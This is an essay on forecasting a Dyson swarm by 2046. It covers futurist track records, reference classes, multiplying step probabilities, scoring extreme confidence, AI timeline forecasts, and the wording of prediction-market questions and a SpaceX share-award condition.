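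Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He has an interest in that verdict because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he published the data. Dan Luu, who took his futurists from Wikipedia's list instead, found the record quite bad, according to *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum summary of his work. The scoring is partly subjective. When Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had an AI model rescore predictions from one of Asimov's articles, its scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten.

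Ray Kurzweil is known for his bold dates, and his forecasts were less accurate the further ahead he looked. By Karnofsky's account, about half of his 1999 forecasts for 2009 were at least weakly true. Among his 1999 forecasts for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post based on a reading of old predictions, offers an explanation for much of this. It argues that informed opinion in any period greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but tend to expect things too soon. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits Kurzweil's results. If the pattern holds, the claim that a swarm is possible deserves more trust than the dates its proponents give.

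The difference in forecast accuracy between information and physical technologies is better established. Albright found it in forecasts from the 1960s, and Kott and Perconti found it again in a set from the 1990s, in which forecasts about sensors scored 95% and those about direct-fire weapons scored 50%. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs and capabilities were already following steady trends. A forecast of a swarm has to be right about both kinds of technology, and the physical part is much larger.

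### When forecasters were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting). By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what then happened in AI.

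| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

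All four results depend on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. That mistake was still serious, and the people with the best general forecasting records were further off than the experts.

Superforecasters and experts were instead too optimistic about physical technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecast was 32 times that amount among superforecasters and 60 times among experts.

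Two mechanical rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, did better than individual forecasters. The no-change rule, which is close to Alexander's rock, did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would have missed the AI results completely. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and probably a little better than predicting no change, but not clearly better than continuing the trend.

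The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about the risks of the coming century. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run, so other people can't settle the matter by siding with them.

### Choosing the reference class

To get a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the present one. That choice often determines the forecast. If a Dyson swarm is like other megaprojects, it will be late and over budget but will probably be finished. If it is a plan for settling space, its precedents include Clarke's Mars robots and O'Neill's mass driver. If it is the next step in computing, it belongs to the field where forecasters have most often been right or too cautious.

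Even the bare fact that nobody has built a swarm allows very different answers. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never happened, gives the chance of a first occurrence in the next m years, after n years without one, as

m / (n + m + 1).

If the count starts with Dyson's proposal in 1960, the formula gives a 20/87, or 23%, chance of a swarm in the next twenty years. If it starts with the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago, the chance is about 0.007%. If it starts only when AI can run factories, there are no years of failure to count yet, and the chance is 95%. None of these numbers should be trusted, because the choice of starting date determines the result.

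People can misuse reference classes in two ways. They can reject every class because they think their case is special. Flyvbjerg, in *Introduction: The Iron Law of Megaproject Management*, calls this "uniqueness bias" and finds it in the planners of most megaprojects. They can also pick a class because it gives the answer they want. Erdil and Kokotajlo had a dispute of this kind over Hofstadter's law, about whether AI forecasts belong with late projects or with steady trends.

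Forecasters can write down the reference class, and the test for belonging to it, before they count the outcomes. They can also ask themselves whether they would accept the same class if it gave the opposite answer. When several classes seem reasonable, they can report the range of results instead of their favourite. Anyone who says that this case is different should name a difference that others can check, such as factories that copy themselves, rather than say that AI changes everything.

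Dividing the claim and finding a reference class for each part also helps. Progress in AI belongs with computing, where the 2022 forecasters expected much slower advances than occurred. The first automated factories belong with new physical technology, where forecasts have been less accurate and plants have cost more than planned. Wartime production is a fair comparison for the first few doublings, but not for the thirtieth. Mining and manufacturing on another planet have no reference class because nobody has done either on an industrial scale, so forecasters must rely on physics and guesswork.

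## Putting a probability on a claim with a near deadline

The sceptic who argued with Kokotajlo in 2022 gave a Dyson swarm within eight years a 99.9999% chance of not happening, which leaves one chance in a million. A few replies later, he gave an 80% chance that known physics rules out machines that copy themselves fast enough. That leaves a 20% chance that physics allows them. If a swarm needs such machines, then

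P(swarm) = P(the machines are possible) × P(swarm, if they are possible).

Dividing 0.000001 by 0.2 gives 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. That is the implied probability that all the other requirements are met, including capable AI, the first factories, fast enough growth and nobody stopping the project.

The two numbers can be reconciled. The sceptic expected AGI in the mid-2030s, after the deadline. Suppose he gave a 5% chance to AGI by 2026, 1% to self-copying machines within a year of that, 5% to enough growth by 2030, and 20% to no interference. Multiplying these by the 20% for physics gives one in a million.

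But he doesn't seem to have reached his 99.9999% that way. It was closer to an emphatic "no" than to a real estimate like his 80%. He reserved his one in a million for a discovery about wormholes and time machines, although fast replicators, at one in five, were a much likelier route. Later in the exchange he admitted that he had underestimated what nanobots could do. Anyone who might change their mind that easily should leave room for a mistake. A 1% chance that his reasoning was wrong, with a 1% chance of a swarm in that case, would alone add one in 10,000, a hundred times his total.

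### How the deadline changes the odds

Some events are about equally likely to happen in any year. If the chance is h a year, the chance that the event happens within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

For very unlikely events, this is close to n × h, so a chance of one in a million over eight years becomes about 2.5 in a million over twenty.

A Dyson swarm, by contrast, takes time to build even if everything goes well. Suppose the first factories take three years after capable AI arrives, and industry then takes seven and a half years to reach 1% of the Sun's output, as in the earlier example where doubling times fell from a year to six weeks. A swarm then can't exist until ten and a half years after the AI arrives. The table assumes that capable AI has a 7% chance of arriving each year and that every later step is certain to succeed.

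| Years until the deadline | Chance that AI has arrived | Chance of a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44% | 0% |
| 10 | 52% | 0% |
| 12 | 58% | 10% |
| 15 | 66% | 28% |
| 20 | 77% | 50% |
| 30 | 89% | 76% |

The best defence of a tiny probability for an eight-year deadline is that if the work takes more than eight years, the date of AGI hardly matters. But the same reasoning makes the eight-year figure nearly useless for estimating the probability by 2046, because extending the deadline to twenty years raises the chance from zero to as much as 50%.

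It also shows when to revise the probability. On this schedule AI has to arrive by mid-2036, or by mid-2031 if industry doubles only every four months. If AI still couldn't run a factory in 2036, the claim would almost certainly be false, even with ten years left.

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates, and it changes them often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating the date, by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Both gave similar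 dates to the old method, which extrapolates the length of the coding tasks AI can do.

In November the group revised its forecast again. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

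Other forecasters expect a longer wait, partly because they are forecasting different things. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions for a weak and a stronger form of general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

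| Forecast | What has to exist | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, a language puzzle test, a school maths exam and an old video game | Median August 2028 |
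| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and can assemble a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

The medians in the last row apply only if AGI arrives this century, so a typical expert gives AGI roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arriving by 2050.

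Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Halstead thought the 70% and nearly 90% given by the group's model were too confident, so he adjusted them to get his own figures.

Two writers pushed back in November. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50% and complained that many people were catching up on evidence they should have noticed months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagreed more deeply. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI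 2027* or METR's trend implied.

Naam's evidence is very valuable because it comes from real work, but it covers only a few months. METR's estimate comes from inside a different company.

### A worked example for 2046

The table below splits the swarm claim into four steps. Each percentage is illustrative and gives the chance of that step if the earlier ones have happened. Published forecasts exist only for the first step, and they don't use exactly this definition or date.

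| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2034 | 85% | 55% | 15% |
| Self-copying industry is working by the end of 2037 | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| It can double every 2.9 months on average | 50% | 15% | 2% |
| No physical or political obstacle stops it | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| **Swarm captures 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046** | **15%** | **1%** | **0.0015%** |

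The 55% in the first row is for someone who trusts Metaculus's median of October 2032. Someone who trusts the AI Futures Project might say 85%, after allowing for some chance of a deliberate slowdown, and someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might say 15%.

The probability in the third row is low because 2.9 months is shorter than the low end of Binder's range for existing methods, so industry would have to speed up as it grew. The fourth row covers waste heat, scarce materials, war, law and the possibility that nobody wants a swarm enough to finish it.

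The fast result is about 10,000 times the slow one, and most of that gap comes from the physical steps. The AI row accounts for a factor of less than six, while the other three rows together account for a factor of 1,800. The date of AGI, which people argue about most, is therefore the least important disagreement in the table for this deadline. Even if AI were certain to match top experts by 2034, the middle result would rise only from 1% to 1.8%.

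Fixed dates make the results a little too low because they exclude some paths that would work, such as AI arriving in 2036 and building an industry that doubles every month. A fuller model would randomly draw an arrival date, a construction time and a doubling time, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the swarm was finished by the end of 2046. This would be tidier, but it would still depend on a guess about doubling times.

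### Why multiplying steps can mislead

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying probabilities that were estimated separately gives a result that is too low, because the same facts often make several steps easier at once.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that engineering turns out to be easy for advanced AI. In that case each of the three physical steps has a 90% chance of success, and otherwise each has a 5% chance. Someone who considers any one step alone will give it 13.5%, and multiplying three of those gives about 0.25%. The right answer is

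0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 7.3%,

which is 30 times higher. If the first self-copying factory works, you have probably learned that engineering is easy, so the next step deserves much more than 13.5%.

A sceptic can also lower the estimate by splitting the claim into more steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. Few people are willing to assign 98% to a step they have never seen done, so the more steps they list, the lower the estimate tends to be. A list of steps can also leave out alternatives, since a plan that fails on Mercury might succeed on the asteroids.

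Proponents more often make the opposite mistake of leaving steps out. With the middle inputs, stopping after the second row of the worked example gives 16.5%, about 17 times the full result. Readers can make the same mistake with forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, by repeating the date without that condition.

A vivid story makes missing steps hard to notice. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors had to choose between a vague forecast, which is more likely to be true, and a detailed one, which gives people specific hypotheses to examine even if each is unlikely. So *AI 2027*'s swarm of 2035 can be useful even if it is improbable. Even if every episode is believable, the whole sequence will probably fail somewhere.

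### What a wrong 99.9999% costs

Forecasters commonly use two scores, and in the versions here lower is better for both. If p is the probability you gave the event, and the outcome o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²,

logarithmic score = −ln(probability you gave to what actually happened).

Both reward honesty, because you expect to do best by stating the probability you really believe. They differ in how they treat extreme confidence.

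| Chance given to "no swarm" | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9999% improves your score very little when you are right. One miss cancels the gain from about 900 correct forecasts under the logarithmic score, and from about 200 under the Brier score. The Brier score barely distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million, so the logarithmic score is a better choice for claims like this, where people disagree about how small the chance is.

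Neither score can show that a single forecast of 99.9999% was justified. To test that level of confidence, you would have to make millions of such forecasts and check that about one in a million was wrong. A well-calibrated forecaster who made one a day would be wrong about once every 2,700 years. Enormous amounts of data, or well-tested physics applied to a simple case, can justify that much confidence, but nobody has either for the behaviour of superhuman AI over eight years.

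A forecast can be firmly sceptical without taking that risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. The post defines "powerful AI" more precisely than Anthropic did and describes what would have to happen first for the prediction to be likely. If the prediction comes true, the penalty for the 6% forecast will be 2.8 on the logarithmic scale, while the penalty for a forecast of one in a million would have been 13.8. If the prediction fails, the penalty for the 6% forecast will be only 0.06.

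### What a good record on AI is worth

People who take Kokotajlo's bolder claims seriously usually cite his forecasting record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, "He got it all right", then conceded that this wasn't literally true.

The story, *What 2026 looks like*, described companies training chatbots to answer questions, a chatbot craze in 2023, and a later shift from making models bigger to letting them run longer before answering. It predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026 but that AI wouldn't yet have sped up world economic growth. Kokotajlo fully expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged critics to produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021.

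He also got some predictions wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He expected waves of AI propaganda and an internet divided into political territories, and he accepted in an interview with Asterisk that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. He also expected new chip factories to ease the shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were delayed.

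Clara Collier, interviewing Kokotajlo for Asterisk, asked whether this showed that people with bullish forecasts underestimate how long physical work takes. He called that a myth, saying that chip factories were one case among many and that he had correctly predicted self-driving cars wouldn't take off. It is only one case, but a chip factory is the closest thing in his story to the first factory of a self-copying industry, and he expected it too soon.

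He and his colleagues have also graded *AI 2027*. By early 2026, progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The best score on a test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

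By August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%, although China had not pooled its AI projects the way the scenario described. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right about Anthropic, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

These are impressive results for such a specific scenario. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, and their choices affect the result. For example, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the figure from 65% to 75%. They published their calculations, so others can check them.

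If you look only at the forecaster who did well, you will overrate boldness, because other bold forecasts have done worse or can't be scored yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also marks as false one programmer's claim that his own project would have AGI by the end of that year, on which he had offered to bet up to $100,000.

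Accurate one-year forecasts don't settle when AGI will arrive either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who doesn't think benchmarks measure progress towards AGI could expect high scores and still think AGI is decades away. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Erdil's company.

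Longer forecasts can also fail because of one bad input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used trends in computing to estimate when AI would transform the economy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later verdict that her figures for spending and the price of computing were close, but that AI methods improved by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% she took mainly from one paper. Over ten years, efficiency grows 14-fold at 30% a year and 59,000-fold at 200%. Cotra had said the 30% figure was the one she was least sure of.

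A forecast for a Dyson swarm could also depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. If two industries started at the same size, one that doubled every three months would be about 260,000 times larger after nine years than one that doubled every six months.

Suppose the AI Futures Project's record is strong evidence that AI will match top experts by 2034, four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The middle estimate for this first step would then rise from 55% to 83%, but the chance of a swarm by 2046 would rise only from 1% to 1.5%. To raise that chance much further, you would need a record of predicting how quickly automated factories get built and multiply, which nobody has yet.

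## Wording and resolving forecasts about megascale engineering

The estimates in the worked example were for the chance that a Dyson swarm captures 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046. Most published forecasts about Dyson swarms are about other events, such as the start of construction or an AI becoming able to build one. Their percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what would make each forecast come true.

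### What the existing questions measure

*Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), a Metaculus question, asks about the start of construction. In November 2025, the forecast from 46 people was 0.3%. The question is due to close on 1 January 2036, so the five years will be over by then only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If AGI came in October 2032, Metaculus's median forecast for the stronger form of general AI, the five years would end in October 2037.

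Manifold is a site where people trade on predictions with play money. For its question *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, a structure must capture and use at least 1% of the Sun's output, and at least three independent space agencies must confirm this with official measurements. Any design counts, and the builders can be humans, an aligned AI or a rogue one. In December 2025, traders gave a 4% chance to 2025–2049 and a 59% chance to "never", which here means not before 2200.

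The rules for Manifold's *Will there be a Dyson Sphere around the Sun before 2070?* use the same 1% threshold, but the structure only has to be "capable of harnessing" that much on 1 January 2070. It must form a ring around the Sun, rather than a cluster of fewer than 50 large objects. The rules don't name anyone to measure its capacity. Traders give the Dyson sphere a 15% chance.

Neither set of rules specifies whether the 1% refers to sunlight captured or power delivered, which could change the required size of the swarm fivefold.

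These forecasts can be consistent even though Metaculus's 0.3% for starting construction is far below Manifold's 4% for finishing it, which is harder. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, Manifold's question allows about twelve more years than Metaculus's.

### Christiano's 15% and 40%

The best-known forecasts come from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center. In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

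In the same answer he called the phrasing slightly odd, because building a Dyson sphere is more "a property of a civilization" with a lot of physical infrastructure. He took a Dyson sphere to mean roughly a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 45% of the Sun's output. He later spoke of growth by a factor of a billion from today, which would be 0.005% of the Sun's output. The two versions are 13 doublings apart.

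He also said that his numbers were six to nine months old and that all of them were "pretty made up". When Patel pressed him, he gave even odds that AI would be smart enough within about four years, and even odds that it could then do people's jobs without a lot of extra engineering. Together these give 25%, which he lowered to allow for deliberate slowdowns, poor deployment and late training runs. He thought the same reasoning might give 60% by 2040 instead of 40%, and he didn't know which figure he would endorse.

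The 15% makes more sense as a claim about what a civilisation could do once AI was doing human jobs than as a forecast of a finished sphere, which would be extraordinarily bold. Christiano thought AI would have to be doing those jobs within three or four years, which left two or three years before 2030. Finishing the sphere in that time would mean going from today's energy supply to 45% of the Sun's output, which takes 43 doublings, or one every 17 to 25 days. But if he only meant what such a civilisation could do, it's unclear why he allowed a couple of years between AI doing human jobs and the Dyson sphere, unless he was including some of the industry needed to build it.

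A Manifold user turned Christiano's numbers into a market, *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* In April 2025 its prices were 8% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The 2040 price is exactly Christiano's figure, which appears in the market's description, so it is hardly an independent estimate.

Traders soon asked what "capable" meant. The creator replied that the AI must control enough industry to build the sphere, and a trader asked how anyone would test that. Another pointed out that humans are arguably capable already but would take a long time. The creator joked that if an AI seemed capable, they could ask it how to resolve the market, and asked for better wording.

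In December 2025, traders on a separate Manifold market put the chance that humanity would build a Dyson sphere or swarm before 2040 at 4%. Quoting Christiano's 40% as the chance of a swarm therefore gives a figure ten times higher than theirs.

### Hard cases

A good way to test a forecasting question is to imagine outcomes that are hard to classify and work out how the question would resolve in each case. The answers in the Metaculus column below are based on the question's title.

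| What happens | Metaculus: under construction | Manifold: 1% confirmed by agencies | Manifold: capable of 1% in 2070 | Manifold: AI capable of building one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype collector reaches orbit | Perhaps yes | No | No | No |
| An AI could build a swarm, but nobody wants one | No | No | No | Yes, if anyone can tell |
| A 1% swarm is complete but switched off | Unclear, since construction is over | No | Yes | Yes |
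| A 1% swarm works, but only two space agencies still exist | Yes, if it is still growing | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 1% swarm works, but no humans are left | Nobody to answer | Nobody to answer | Nobody to answer | Nobody to answer |

Relying on space agencies is a weakness because agencies merge and close, and private companies or AIs might be doing all the measuring by the time a swarm exists. Under the rules, the market would then resolve to "never" in 2200 even though the swarm was clearly visible.

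The same market's rules explicitly include a sphere built by a rogue AI. In the ending of *AI 2027* where AI kills everyone and then rings the Sun with satellites, bets on 2025–2049 would be correct, but no agencies would be left to confirm the result and no one would be left to pay the winnings.

Human extinction is too likely to ignore here, at least by Metaculus's own numbers. By October 2025, 142 forecasters gave a 2% probability on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), about seven times the figure for a swarm under construction. Nobody would be left to score the forecasters if humans were extinct, so these forecasts are a poor guide to swarms built after that.

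This problem may have affected Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024). The median in August 2025 was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, about two and a half times today's energy supply. In February 2025, when 19 people had answered, Metaculus showed a 0.5% chance of less than 50,000 terawatt-hours, under a third of today's supply. Extinct humans would consume nothing, so anyone who gives extinction a 2% chance should give that range at least 2%. The two groups of forecasters differed, but some people on the energy question seem to have left out the worlds in which nobody could score them.

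Otherwise the energy question is the best worded of the series, because statisticians publish the number every year. The forecasts also show that most forecasters are far from expecting a swarm, since two and a half times today's energy is only 1.3 of the 37.5 doublings. In the February forecast, the chance of more than 100 million terawatt-hours, or 600 times today's supply, was 0.4%, roughly in line with the 0.3% for a swarm under construction.

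### Why thin, long-dated markets are weak evidence

Few people have answered the swarm question, and they disagree. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a forecast of 1% from 37 people, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. Less than a year later, 46 people had answered and the forecast had fallen by more than two-thirds. Questions that resolve sooner attract far more forecasters. By July 2026, 755 people on Metaculus had forecast the best score on an AI reasoning test before 2027.

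Manifold's prices are also inconsistent with each other. The left-hand prices below are sums of the prices for individual periods in the market on the year of the first Dyson sphere, and the right-hand ones come from separate yes-or-no markets in December 2025.

| Dyson sphere before | Added up from the year market | Separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| 2075 | 16% | 12% |
| 2100 | 25% | 11% and 18% |
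| 2150 | 33% | 43% |
| 2200 | 41% | 55% |

Different rules could explain some of the gaps. But two markets whose titles differed only in the date stood at 12% for "before 2075" and 11% for "before 2100". These probabilities are inconsistent if the rules match, since anything built before 2075 is also built before 2100.

In a busy market, someone would quickly correct this. You could buy "no" on 2075 for 88 and "yes" on 2100 for 11. At least one of them must pay 100, so you would make at least 1 on the 99 you spent, though you might have to wait 49 years for it.

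The long wait for payment also keeps the prices of unlikely events high. Suppose you are sure there will be no Dyson sphere before 2050. You can buy "no" at 96 and collect 100 at the end of 2049, a return of under 0.2% a year. Most people would rather use their money, even play money, for something else, so a price of 4% may mean only that nobody bothered to push it lower.

These markets are very weak evidence about whether a swarm will exist by 2046, but they are useful for finding bad wording because traders look for loopholes.

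### SpaceX's 100 terawatts of compute a year

A badly worded condition matters little on a forecasting site, but Elon Musk has a SpaceX share award that depends on such a condition. Under the *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026), effective 23 March, he received 60.4 million restricted shares, or about 302 million after a five-for-one split in May. They would be worth about $41 billion at the $135 per share that SpaceX expected to charge when it went public.

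The shares vest in 12 portions as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but none vest until the company completes "non-Earth-based data centers capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year". There is no deadline, though Musk has to keep working for SpaceX.

A terawatt is already a rate of energy per second, so "terawatts per year" is like "miles per hour per year". The unit makes sense for power that is increasing, but it is an odd way to describe what a finished data centre delivers. The condition has at least three possible meanings.

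| Possible meaning | Power running off Earth | Compared with world energy supply today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year | 11.4 gigawatts | 0.06% |
| 100 terawatts running at once | 100 terawatts | 5 times |
| 100 terawatts of new capacity every year | 300–500 terawatts, if satellites last three to five years | 15–25 times |

Dawn's *SpaceX ties Elon Musk's compensation to Mars colonisation goal* reads the data-centre condition as 100 terawatts running at once, equal to about 100,000 nuclear reactors. SpaceX probably meant 100 terawatts of new capacity every year. It says in another document that it wants to "grow AI compute to terawatts annually", and the target for its chip project, Terafab, is also in terawatts of hardware a year. But the condition is about what the data centres can deliver, which doesn't include new data centres.

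The terawatt-hours version assumes that the condition contains a mistake, but it shows how much the unit matters, since it would take only about 11 times the power of SpaceX's two Colossus sites in and around Memphis.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines a watt, a terawatt and compute in its glossary, but not a terawatt of compute. It defines compute as infrastructure, including processors, networking, storage and power systems. This definition leaves open whether to count the electricity that reaches the chips, a satellite's total consumption or the rated output of its solar panels.

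The board of directors, or a committee it picks, decides whether SpaceX has met the condition, and its interpretation is final and binding. Musk chairs the board and, after the share sale, was due to hold about 82% of the votes, enough to elect every director. The company and Musk can also change the agreement if both sign. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the board's certificate as independent evidence, though this doesn't mean the board would certify something absurd.

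SpaceX set a clearer condition for some of its finance chief's share options, which vest when the cost per ton to orbit falls by 50%, 80% and 90% from its April 2022 level. That condition has a quantity, a starting point and thresholds, although SpaceX still calculates the cost itself.

Even 100 terawatts running at once would be about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output, and would have to double 35 times to reach 1%. If Musk's shares vest, that will be strong evidence that industry in space can grow, but there will still be nothing resembling a Dyson swarm.

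### A model question

The question below tries to deal with these problems.

Forecasters could be given this question: "Will collectors built by humans, or by AI that originated on Earth, capture at least 1% of the Sun's output by the end of 2046?" For a "yes", working collectors must together intercept an average of at least 3.85 × 10²⁴ watts of sunlight over 30 consecutive days, ending by midnight UTC on 31 December 2046, and turn at least a tenth of it into electricity, power beams or other useful work. Prototypes count only for the sunlight they catch, while plans, unfinished collectors and an AI's ability to build a swarm don't count. Two groups that are neither owned nor funded by the swarm's owner must publish measurements made with different instruments. Evidence about the 30 days can appear until the end of 2047. If the measurements are missing or disagree, a panel of three people,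 named when the question opens, decides by majority vote before July 2048. Each panelist also names a successor. They answer "yes" if they think it more likely than not that the swarm met the threshold. The panel follows the wording as it stood on opening day and, if that allows two readings, chooses the one that requires more captured sunlight. If no panel can meet, the question is void, so forecasters also state, separately, their chance of a swarm in that case.

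The requirement for useful work excludes objects such as a huge sunshade or a cloud of dust, which could block 1% of sunlight without collecting any energy. The one-tenth threshold is low enough that nobody should have to argue about the efficiency of the panels.

Always choosing the stricter reading is a bit unfair to people who forecast "yes", but everyone knows the rule beforehand and can allow for it. If the judge will follow the spirit of the question, as in the market on AI ability, forecasters have to guess how the judge will interpret the question as well as what will happen.

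The last rule is needed because voiding a question changes what the forecast means. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a swarm with people around to judge it, a 1.5% chance of a swarm with nobody left, and a 3% total chance that nobody is left. The best forecast for the scored question is then 1% divided by 97%, or just over 1%, although the true chance of a swarm is 2.5%. Anyone worried mainly about AI takeover would misread the lower number.

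### Earlier signs to watch

Forecasts about the next twenty years may not resolve until 2047. Smaller questions that resolve sooner would help show who is right, but only if the two sides expect different answers.

World energy use fails that test for now. In early 2025 a commenter took Kokotajlo's median of 2031 for a thousandfold rise in energy use, assumed steady growth from 2023, and calculated a 31.6-fold rise by 2027. Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect this. He thought growth would take off only after superintelligence arrived, and his median for 2027 was the same as the commenter's.

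Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil found a better test over dinner, some time after their 2023 dialogue. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, such as ways to check AI for dangerous abilities. They asked when AI assistants would be able to replace engineers in this work, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. If it happened within four, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view of AI, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

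The four years end in late 2027 at the earliest, and neither man seems to have announced a result. Kokotajlo looks likely to win. The test is much easier to meet than the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone, for which his median forecast was already mid-2028. Coding agents may well be good enough for most of his experiments now. But the two didn't agree on a list of experiments, so Kokotajlo decides what counts as "most".

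If Kokotajlo won, that would be evidence only about software, so the later signs have to be physical. The levels in the last column are suggestions.

| Sign | Where it stands | Level worth taking seriously |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces engineers for Kokotajlo's experiments | Close, perhaps already there | Most of a list fixed in advance |
| AI does AI research without people | Not yet | A leading company's progress continues for six months with no human researchers |
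| Working robots | Output doubles about every three years | Ten million robots, doubling yearly for three years, with robots doing most of the building |
| A factory that copies itself on Earth | None | Makes 99% of its own mass, including motors and chips |
| Mass delivered to orbit | 7,400 tonnes by Falcon rockets in total, up to March 2026 | A million tonnes in one year |
| Power capacity off Earth | About 25 megawatts | 250 gigawatts |
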